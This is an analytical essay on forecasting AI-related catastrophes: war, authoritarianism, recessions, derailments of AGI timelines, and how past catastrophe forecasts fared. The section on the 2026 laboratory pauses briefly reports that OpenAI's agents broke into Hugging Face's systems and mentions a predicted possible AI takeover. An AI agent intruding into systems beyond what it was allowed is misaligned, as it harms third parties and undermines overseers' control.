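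The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, a question closer to geopolitics. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Forecasters who expected a higher total argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

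The two forecasts don't show how much rapid progress adds to the risk, because one is a median number of countries and the other is a probability. Someone who expects the number to stay at two could still see a substantial chance of four or more without rapid progress. But the 25% does set a minimum for the total risk. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the overall chance that four or more of these economies are authoritarian must be at least 5%.

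### AI and the risk of war

Surveys of foreign-policy experts often cover AI and war without connecting them. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 447 people by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in late 2025. Forty per cent foresaw another world war within ten years, and one of the futures they described had AI matching or surpassing human abilities. Like the World Economic Forum's figures, the 40% is a share of respondents, not a probability. It also doesn't show whether those who expected powerful AI thought it would make war more likely.

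The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* includes more precise questions for professional forecasters, such as whether the United States or China will put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, and whether an incident between American and Chinese forces at sea or in the air will kill or injure anyone in the military before then. To connect the two, the forecasters would also have to estimate the chance of such an incident with and without AI in nuclear command.

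In its July 2026 survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations used four possible worlds to ask foreign-policy experts how AI's abilities and governance would affect the global order by 2035. An older Georgetown University project, described by Axios, used three scenarios that combined the future of the AI industry with tension between the United States and China. In one, the industry grows worldwide and tension subsides. In another, globalisation breaks down. Comparing these scenarios can't show whether a growing AI industry makes peace more likely, because the industry and the tension change together.

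The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national-security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The result depends on both how large the experts think the risk is and how much risk they would accept, so two experts who both put the risk at 5% could answer differently if one would tolerate 10% and the other only 1%.

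### When a difference between scenarios is not an effect of AI

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory would change the likelihood of a stock market crash. Someone might think a crash is more likely after a Democratic win without blaming the Democrats, because a weakening economy could both help them win and cause the crash.

AI and war may have a common cause in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that relations between the great powers become tense. Tension raises the chance of rapid AI progress from 10% to 30%, because governments spend more on it, and raises the chance of war from 5% to 20%. Suppose also that AI itself has no effect on war. The chance of war is still about 16% if progress is rapid and 12% if it isn't, because rapid progress is a sign of tense relations. In this example, a government that slowed AI down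 without easing the tension would not reduce the chance of war.

In the cybercrime forecasts, the median expert expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress by 2030 turns out to be rapid. AI abilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, so forecasters probably reasoned that a world on course for rapid progress would already have better AI in 2026, and perhaps more fraud for other reasons too.

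Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. The median economist expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Applied to about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point gap gives 11 million people, which they round down. They caution that the two scenarios probably differ in more than AI, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect. The gap also leaves out any jobs that AI might eliminate even with slow progress.

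Government policy is another difference. Many participants thought rapid progress would make measures such as a universal basic income more likely in the long run. The economists predicted that giving every adult $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, would lower participation by 2 points in 2030. If some of them expected such a payment when they forecast participation with rapid progress, the policy accounts for part of the lower figure.

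Researchers could reduce these problems by holding the common cause fixed. They could ask forecasters for the chance of war under slow and rapid AI progress, first assuming tense relations and then assuming calm ones. The forecaster in the example above would answer 20% for both speeds of progress if relations were tense and 5% for both if they were calm, which would show that they thought AI progress did not affect the chance of war. But each additional condition multiplies the number of questions, and this survey already took most of a working day.

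### A collapse in AI investment

AI could also cause an economic shock by disappointing investors. The three scenarios don't cover this directly, because they describe what AI can do but not how much companies spend on it. Slow progress might make investors withdraw, but investment can also collapse while a technology keeps improving. Internet use, for example, continued to grow after technology shares crashed in 2000.

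Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025. That equals about 1.5% of American output, although not all of it was for AI or spent in the United States. If all of it had been spent on American goods and services, halving it in a year would directly reduce output by about 0.75%. With growth otherwise at 2.5%, the economy would still expand. Imported chips make the direct loss smaller, since buying fewer of them mostly reduces foreign output. A recession would probably require further damage, such as households spending less because share prices fall, or data-centre companies failing to repay their loans.

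Such a crash could easily be hidden in the economists' forecasts, because the growth figures are five-year averages. If output grew by 2.5% in four of the years and fell by 2.5% in the other, growth would average 1.5% a year. That is above the 1.0% that the median economist gave as a bad case for 2030, even though a 2.5% fall in one year would be a severe recession. The median forecast under slow AI progress was growth of 2.0% a year, so the economists evidently didn't expect disappointing AI to cause a long slump, but they may have thought a short one quite likely.

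Central banks often study a possible crash with a stress test, in which they estimate whether banks could survive a severe fall in prices and output. The test can show that banks need more capital, but they usually don't assign the crash a probability, so the test doesn't help a planner compare it with a pandemic. The planner would also need estimates of how likely the crash is and how likely it is to cause a recession.

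### How tension raises the chance of a deep recession

Growth-at-risk models estimate the bad end of the range of possible growth. Just as Solvency II asks how much an insurer could lose in a very bad year, these models ask how badly the economy could do. An ordinary forecasting model estimates average growth. A growth-at-risk model also estimates, for example, the 5th percentile, the level that growth has only a 5% chance of falling below. A simple version is

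q = a + b × F + c × G

where q is the 5th percentile of growth over the next year, F measures how hard it is to borrow, and G measures geopolitical tension. The analyst estimates a, b and c from past data, and repeats the exercise for other percentiles. Tension might lower the median from 2% to 1.5% but lower the 5th percentile from −1% to −3%. A forecaster who looked only at the median would then think it mattered little.

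For G, an analyst can use the geopolitical risk index of Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, two economists at the Federal Reserve. The index measures the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. It jumped at the start of both world wars and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Caldara and Iacoviello found that after the index rises, investment and employment tend to fall and the risk of very bad economic outcomes increases.

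With such a model, an analyst could connect AI to a recession through tension. Suppose the annual chance of a deep recession is 12% when tension is high and 4% when it is low. If rapid AI progress raised the chance of high tension from 20% to 40%, the chance of a deep recession would rise from 5.6% to 7.2%. Doubling the chance of high tension would raise the risk of recession by less than a third, because many recessions happen in years when tension is low.

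Past data can help estimate the 12% and the 4%, but not how much AI would raise tension. That estimate has to come from the kind of conditional forecast that most surveys of AI and war don't include. Past data may also be a poor guide to the 12% and the 4% if advanced AI changes how economies respond to conflict. For example, a country that depends on imported AI chips could lose far more output in a dispute over Taiwan, which makes many of them, than it did in earlier crises.

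## How do war, pandemic and depression change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Wars and recessions can delay AI, for example by destroying chip factories or discouraging investors. A derailment is a delay to AI progress caused by war, pandemic, depression, regulation or a deliberate pause. Many forecasters leave derailments out without saying so. Someone who dates advanced AI by extending a trend in computing power assumes that no war will disrupt chip production. Another forecaster may agree about the technology but give a later date because they allow for a war.

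### Conditioning on no catastrophe

Some people try to remove this difference by asking for the date by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 50% likely, on the condition that civilisation doesn't collapse first. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* that this condition, taken literally, gives an earlier date than assuming other catastrophes are impossible. He thinks most people answer as if they were making that assumption, and that doing so is more useful.

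In his example, Alice thinks that without a nuclear war AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that without AGI a nuclear war is certain within the same 100 years, and equally likely at any time. Whichever comes first prevents the other. If she ignores war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. But if AGI would take 80 years, there is an 80% chance that war comes first, so most futures with late AGI fail the condition, while most of those with early AGI meet it. The chance that AGI has arrived by year t, given that it comes before war, is

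1 − (1 − t/100)²

This probability reaches one half after about 29 years. Garrabrant gives 33 years, which is the mean of these dates, not the median. By either measure, adding a grave danger to Alice's forecast brings her AGI date forward by more than 15 years.

In a different procedure, proposed by Garrabrant, the forecaster draws a possible future at random. If it ends in nuclear war in year 60, the forecaster replaces it with another future in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year 60, and repeats this until AGI comes first. Ordinary conditioning also discards the future with the war, but may replace it with one in which AGI arrives in year 10. Garrabrant's procedure gives Alice's original answer of 50 years.

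A commenter on the post showed the same problem with a landing on another planet. Suppose someone expects a landing in 50 years if all goes well, but sees a 40% chance of an economic disaster that would delay it. The average forecast is 54 years if the delay would be ten years, and 62 if it would be 30. But if the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the forecast drops back to 50 years, so making the disaster worse can make the forecast earlier.

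Others objected that catastrophes and AI are not independent. War has sped up computing before, as with ENIAC, and could bring AGI closer by making governments spend more on developing it. Alice may also think that fast technological progress makes both AGI and nuclear war more likely. One commenter doubted that Garrabrant's procedure measures anything clear in that case, and thought it simpler to ask what she would predict if the other dangers were removed.

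If war and advanced AI share a cause, conditioning on no war can lower the forecast for AI. Suppose there is an even chance that relations between the great powers become tense. Tension raises the chance of advanced AI by 2045 from 40% to 80%, and the chance of war from zero to 50%. The overall chance of AI is 60%. Learning that there was no war makes calm relations more likely, which lowers the chance of AI to 53%, even though war has no effect on AI in this example.

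### Competing risks

Statisticians call two events competing risks when whichever happens first prevents the other. If AI arrives at a steady rate a and a derailing shock at a steady rate d, the chance that AI comes first and within T years is

a / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T))

The first part is AI's share of the two rates. The second is the chance that at least one of the events happens within T years, with e being about 2.718. With AI at 5% a year and shocks at 1% a year, the chance of AI first within 20 years is

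0.05/0.06 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) = 0.58

With no shocks it would be 63%. (The formula lets events happen at any moment. Counting in whole years, as the earlier formula for hazard rates does, would give 64%.)

A shock with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, but the loss is only 5 percentage points. The loss is smaller because in some of the futures with a shock, AI arrives before it, and in others AI would have taken longer than 20 years anyway.

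A careful forecaster could give different median times to AI from the same rates, depending on how the question is worded. The median is 13.9 years if shocks are impossible, 15.3 years if a shock can stop AI for good, and 11.6 years on the literal condition that AI comes before any shock.

Most shocks would probably delay AI without ending it. The table uses the same two rates but changes what happens after the first shock, and ignores any later ones.

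| Effect of the shock | Chance of AI within 20 years |
|---|---|
| AI progress stops for good | 58.2% |
| AI progress stops for ten years | 60.0% |
| AI progress stops for five years | 61.5% |
| No shocks happen | 63.2% |
| AI arrives at twice the rate | 65.7% |

The differences are larger over longer periods. AI has a 17% chance of never arriving if shocks stop it for good, but it still arrives eventually if they only delay it by five years. In the last row, a war makes governments rush AI, so a forecaster has to decide whether a war would speed up or delay AI before estimating the size of the effect.

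### A date for AGI that allows for "never"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the LEAP panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives the overall chances.

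| Year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If one person held all these views, their overall probability would be 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date headlines would quote. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it happens, with a median date of 2047 if it does.

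The remaining 20% covers every reason the panel might not agree by 2100, including technical failure and derailment. The definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the system must be commercially available, the 20% also covers success in secret, and a ban on sales could prevent a "yes" even after somebody had built a system this capable.

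Global catastrophes probably account for less than half of the 20%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, and some of those catastrophes would come after AGI or be caused by it. Smaller events could also delay AGI, but if it was expected in 2050, few would delay it until after 2100.

### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) explicitly includes the risk of derailment in its forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They use "transformative AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. They divided its arrival by 2043 into ten necessary steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the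 earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
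| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The five chances of avoiding derailment multiply to about 38%, which lowers the estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 from 1.06% to 0.4%. The technical steps lower the estimate far more, since it would be only about 1% even if derailment were impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI substantially higher chances for later dates.

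Their figures for derailment are nonetheless high. A 38% chance of avoiding derailment for 20 years corresponds to a risk of nearly 5% a year, five times the rate in the example above. They expect the total risk to be lower if AI arrives within five to ten years, because there would be less time for something to go wrong. At the same yearly rate, the chance of avoiding derailment for ten years would be about 61%.

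Samotsvety's forecasts allow a rough comparison for two of the steps. If the ten-year risks stay steady, a war that kills a million people in a single year has about a 41% chance of happening within 20 years, and a natural pandemic that large has about a 39% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 30% for a derailing war and 10% for a derailing pandemic, so they evidently think a war is much more likely to stop AI than a pandemic with a similar death toll. COVID-19 is evidence for their view of pandemics. It killed millions of people, yet AI progress continued, including OpenAI's release of its GPT-3 language model in mid-2020.

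### Does multiplying ten steps make the answer too low?

If an event requires ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the event has an 11% chance of happening. At 90% per step, the chance is 35%. Anyone who divides an event into enough steps, and is reluctant to call any of them nearly certain, will conclude that it is unlikely. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that their method almost guarantees a low answer, but they say the answer can still be right if every step is necessary and each probability fully accounts for the success of the earlier steps.

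Taking full account of how steps depend on each other is difficult. Suppose five technical steps each have a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, all five succeed 3% of the time. Now suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each step has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five succeed about 30% of the time. A forecaster who has watched four steps succeed should be nearly sure that AI is easy to build, and should give the fifth step an almost 90% chance.

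Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust their figures. For example, they would have put the probability of massive growth in chips and power far below 46% if they had not assumed the earlier steps succeeded. They also adjusted the derailment figures, mostly in ways that make transformative AGI less likely. They think a world on its way to transformative AGI is more likely to see disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics, but less likely to suffer a disruptive natural pandemic.

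A harder criticism is that great success at one step can make up for failure at another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the number of chips needed. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general to allow for different routes, and they considered algorithms more efficient than the brain when estimating costs. They also invite readers to substitute their own probabilities, and expect few to get a result above 10%. A result of 10% requires the ten probabilities to average about 79%.

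A critic argued that if the first five steps have happened by 2043, no war stopped them, so the chance of derailment after that should be small. One of the paper's two authors replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI and prevent it. That makes sense if the technical figures describe what would happen without any derailment. But the paper defines each figure as conditional on the earlier steps having been achieved, so the later figures count some of the same failures again.

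### The technical steps since 2023

Progress since 2023 has tested the software steps more than the physical ones. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, by how long they take skilled people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the highest figure for any model was 1.5 hours when its survey opened in April 2026, and just over three hours by 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is evidence for the first step, since a model that can do hours of skilled work has learned much of what it needs for general work, but it is much weaker evidence about robots.

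The 16% estimate for cost has held up worst. It rested partly on a comparison with the human brain, and a critic read it as implying that imitating one firing of a synapse takes one to ten million arithmetic operations. If so, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with 1,000 neurons, which was already hard to believe in 2023. Today's models are evidence that useful mental work needs far less computation than the comparison suggests, although the hourly cost of AGI is still unclear.

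The 40% estimate for fast learning reflected a worry that an AI might need years of practice to learn some tasks. The same critic answered that developers can train tens of thousands of copies at once, and that people learn to use a new machine in tens of hours. Software suits this training particularly well because a computer can check the results quickly. Tasks in kitchens and on building sites are slower and more expensive to practise.

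Raising both the cost and learning steps to 80%, with nothing else changed, gives 4%, ten times the original estimate. Treated as a single forecaster, the experts on the LEAP panel give AGI about a 27% chance of arriving by 2043. Part of that gap comes from definitions, because the panel's definition of AGI doesn't require robots and allows it to cost five times as much as a human worker.

### Taiwan

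TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A Chinese invasion could stop its factories, make computing more expensive everywhere, cause a depression and lead governments to restrict exports. One event would then affect at least four of the ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use an invasion of Taiwan as their example of a war that derails AI progress. They also argue that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will almost certainly run on conventional chips from very expensive factories.

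Multiplying the steps is misleading if several of them already allow for the same invasion. Suppose an invasion has a 20% chance. Without it, chip production has a 60% chance of growing enough, and computing then has a 30% chance of becoming cheap enough. With it, those chances are 10% and 5%. Overall, chip production has a 50% chance and cheap computing 25%. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of no invasion gives 10%. The correct chance of all three is

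0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144

The first calculation is about 30% too low because it counts the invasion three times. An analyst can avoid this by first estimating the chance of an invasion, then estimating every other figure twice, once assuming an invasion and once assuming none.

If the earlier steps succeeded, war is also less likely to have happened. If chip production grew enough, the chance that there was no invasion rises from 80% to 96%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a world close to transformative AGI is more prone to war, which should lower that figure. But even if the race for AI doubled the chance of an invasion to 40%, the chance of no invasion given enough chips would still be 90%. Their 70% estimate for avoiding a war that derails AI is hard to reconcile with this unless many wars would stop AI without much harm to chip production.

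The effect of an invasion would also depend on when it came. Data centres outside Taiwan would keep running, so a company one year from advanced AI might finish with the chips it already had. A company ten years away would need several new generations of chips and have to wait for other countries to build factories that could make them. A constant rate of derailment doesn't account for this, because the same war could delay progress by ten years if it happened in one decade and by only a few months if it happened in the next.

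### Forecasts that state their condition

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress, has stopped trying to include such delays in its forecasts. Its August 2026 update explains that the forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, for example. Readers couldn't tell which assumption lay behind the earlier dates, because the group's supplementary material implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

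One of the group's simpler models has no input for war. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The inputs are how much AI speeds up programmers now, how quickly that improves, and how large the speed-up must become. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the present speed-up at 2 times and the required one at 20 times. He estimates that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That figure must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts a date in the spring of 2028. A six-month halt in progress would only move the date to the autumn.

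The group's full model gives somewhat different dates and can represent policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. In a separate check, actual progress ran at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

A reader who wants the date for the world as it is has to add the delays back. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose a reader sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and only a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by then if one happens. The reader's overall chance is

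0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

The phrase "conditional on" can still cause Garrabrant's problem. Suppose an Automated Coder would take either one or four years to build, with equal probability, and governments have a 50% chance of stepping in after two years. If forecasters count only the futures in which governments don't intervene before it arrives, the chance of the one-year date rises from 50% to 67%, because a coder built in one year arrives before governments can act. The group seems to mean that forecasters should imagine governments staying out, which leaves the chance at 50%.

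### The laboratory pauses of 2026

AI companies caused some short delays themselves in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. But at Thanksgiving, the blogger thezvi noted in the newsletter *AI #196* that OpenAI had since released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which suggests the interruption was short.

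Delays of this length barely affect a long-range forecast. If advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, stopping all progress for two weeks lowers its chance of arriving within 20 years by less than 0.1 percentage points. A pause at one company has an even smaller effect if its rivals keep working. But for someone who expects a breakthrough within months, a two-month pause by the leading company could noticeably delay the forecast date.

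The 2026 pauses were responses to what AI systems had done, unlike a delay from a natural pandemic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AI-caused delay only a 10% chance of derailing AI by 2043. None of the pauses lasted long enough to count as a derailment in their sense, but they suggest that the chance of a pause rises as AI becomes more capable. A forecaster who estimated that chance from the quiet years before 2026 would have put it too low.

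Forecasts can also make a pause more likely. In November the AI Futures Project published another update, subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. He adds that a coordinated slowdown would push these dates back. If such warnings persuade governments to impose a pause, AI will arrive later than predicted, and the delay won't show whether the forecasters were right about how fast it could have come.

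## How have experts done on catastrophe questions whose dates have passed?

Most forecasts of catastrophe are for 2050 or 2100, and even in the 2022 tournament only the shorter-run questions have been settled. But the dates have passed for a few older forecasts of world war, nuclear attack and man-made disease. Most of these disasters did not happen, although people still dispute two cases. It is harder to say how much this counts against the people who thought them likely.

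### War and automation, as seen from 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early trial of the Delphi method at RAND. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of these 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned about 15 responses each time, so two or three people could shift a median noticeably.

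In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the chance of "another major war". Its final median was 10% within 10 years. For 25 years, the study's summary gives a final median of 25%, but a later chapter gives 20%. The study's sketch of the world in 1984 gives an 80–85% chance of avoiding a third world war until then. These figures are roughly consistent, since a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over 10 years would reach 19% over 20 years and 23% over 25.

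No third world war had broken out by 1974 or 1989. "Major war" is a looser term, however, and the Vietnam War, still fairly small in January 1964, went on to kill more than a million people. The panel had considered this kind of escalation. It thought a major war would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45%) or a minor war already under way (37%). But if the question meant a world war, the panel's forecast wasn't obviously wrong, because it considered no war much more likely than war.

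Members of the automation panel gave the year by which they thought each development had an even chance of happening. The table's range covers the middle half of their answers, from the lower to the upper quartile.

| Development | Median | Range | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | An airliner could still vanish over the ocean in 2014 |
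| Managers and national planners widely use automatic decision-making | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to score |
| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| People extend their intelligence by linking their brains to computers | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Not by 2010 |
| International agreements guarantee everyone a minimum income or similar | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not by 2024 |

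The study lists the developments in order of predicted date, so some others must fall between 1974 and 1979. One was a direct link between shops and banks to check customers' credit, and card companies did introduce electronic credit checks in the 1970s. Another was that automation would take over enough office and service work to displace a quarter of the workforce. Many office tasks did disappear, but employment in the United States grew by about 40% between 1964 and 1979. A third of the panel had expected automation to cause social upheaval.

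Agreement among the panel was a poor guide to accuracy. In the third questionnaire, the median date for the high-IQ machine was 1995, with a range of 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, after more feedback and a clearer definition, the panel was more confident, with a median of 1990 and a range of 1984 to 2000. Machines that could read a question with a diagram and answer it in English arrived only in the 2020s, which is inside the earlier range but outside the later one.

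The panels did best on projects already under way. The space panel expected people to land on the Moon between 1968 and 1970, and they did so in 1969, when the American programme had been running for years. But the study's forecast for 1984 included a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, none of which had happened by then. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) notes a slight disenchantment with such research, but argues that inaccurate forecasts can still help planners if they show which uncertainties people can and cannot reduce.

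### Senator Lugar's survey

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. The 85 who replied included two former American defence secretaries and several former weapons inspectors. Lugar left out serving members of the administration and did not claim that the group represented the whole profession. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) gives the exact questions and the mean and median answers.

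| Event | Mean, 5 years | Median, 5 years | Mean, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| A terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major part of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

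The experts disagreed widely about every risk. For example, one expert put the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years at zero, while four put it at 100%. The answers of 100% pulled the mean well above the median.

Lugar warned that the four risks were not independent, so simply compounding them would not give the total. He still reported a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten, without explaining the calculation. If the risks were independent, the median estimates would give 48% and 67%, close to his figures, and the mean estimates would give 61% and 80%. Positive correlation would lower these totals. Without any assumption about how the risks are correlated, the ten-year means only show that the total is between about 40% and 100%.

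News reports soon dropped these qualifications. CBS News reported that the experts put the chance of an attack at 50% over five years, leaving out Lugar's "as high as". A catalogue by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) of later writing on the survey includes a news post from the environmental group Bellona. The post's link mentions a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade. The experts' median for any nuclear attack, including one by a government, was 20%.

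No nuclear attack, major biological terrorist attack or large dirty bomb attack had occurred by 2015. If the risks were independent, the median five-year estimates implied a 52% chance of no attack at all. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk was therefore mistaken to remark in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid.

### Do Syria's chemical attacks count?

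On 21 August 2013, within the ten years, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. This was a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities, but Lugar had asked about a terrorist attack. The United States and several other governments blamed the Syrian army, while Syria's government blamed rebels. If the army was responsible, the answer to the chemical question is "no", unless an attack by a government on its own people counts as terrorism.

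The nuclear question covered any attacker, while the biological, chemical and radiological questions covered only terrorists. In his review of the results, Lugar described the combined forecast of 70% as the risk of "some type of WMD attack" (WMD stands for weapon of mass destruction). The Damascus attack fits that description. A reader could therefore reasonably say that the event covered by the combined forecast happened, even though none of the four individual events did.

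In 2007, insurgents in Iraq blew up several trucks carrying chlorine. These were certainly terrorist attacks with a chemical, but the explosions probably killed more people than the gas did. Lugar's question has no definition of "numerous" deaths and no rule about what must cause them. A death threshold and a named authority to settle disputes would have prevented most of these problems.

The experts' forecasts of new nuclear powers are easier to check. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within 20. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, and no other country had become a nuclear power by early 2025. Some respondents may have left North Korea out of their answers, because it announced in February 2005 that it already had weapons. Only three of the 63 people who answered the 20-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

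### A bet on a biological disaster

In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties "in a single event within a six-month period" starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror, he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Pinker bet against this.

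Rees argued that advances in biotechnology would enable thousands or even millions of people to cause such a disaster. He worried about lone individuals as well as organised groups, and doubted that governments could enforce regulations worldwide. Pinker replied that people overestimate the chance of disasters they can easily imagine.

COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone. Rees won the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory, because that would be a bioerror, and Pinker won if it spread naturally from animals. UnHerd reported that the bet was still unsettled after its deadline had passed. In June 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) asked whether it was time to name a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, thought that Rees should win but that Pinker probably would.

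Rees and Pinker could have agreed in advance what to do if the cause was unclear, such as letting a panel decide which origin was more likely, or dividing the money according to the probability the panel gave each origin. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about either man's judgement, because the terms don't include probabilities. The stake was only $400, and Rees might have thought the publicity worth that much even if he expected to lose.

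### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a more systematic set of forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance of each event within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, once the 25 years had passed. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four experts on nuclear weapons. Of the 34 who answered in 1997, 11 counted as nuclear experts and nine as experts on borders or secession. The others were also highly educated.

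For the nuclear questions, participants in each year estimated how likely each of 21 possible new nuclear powers, including "any terrorist group", was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Participants in 1997 also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change or regions would break away. Nine of these changes happened within 25 years, including the secession of South Sudan and changes to the borders of Ukraine and Georgia.

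Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

| Measure | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
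| Average Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
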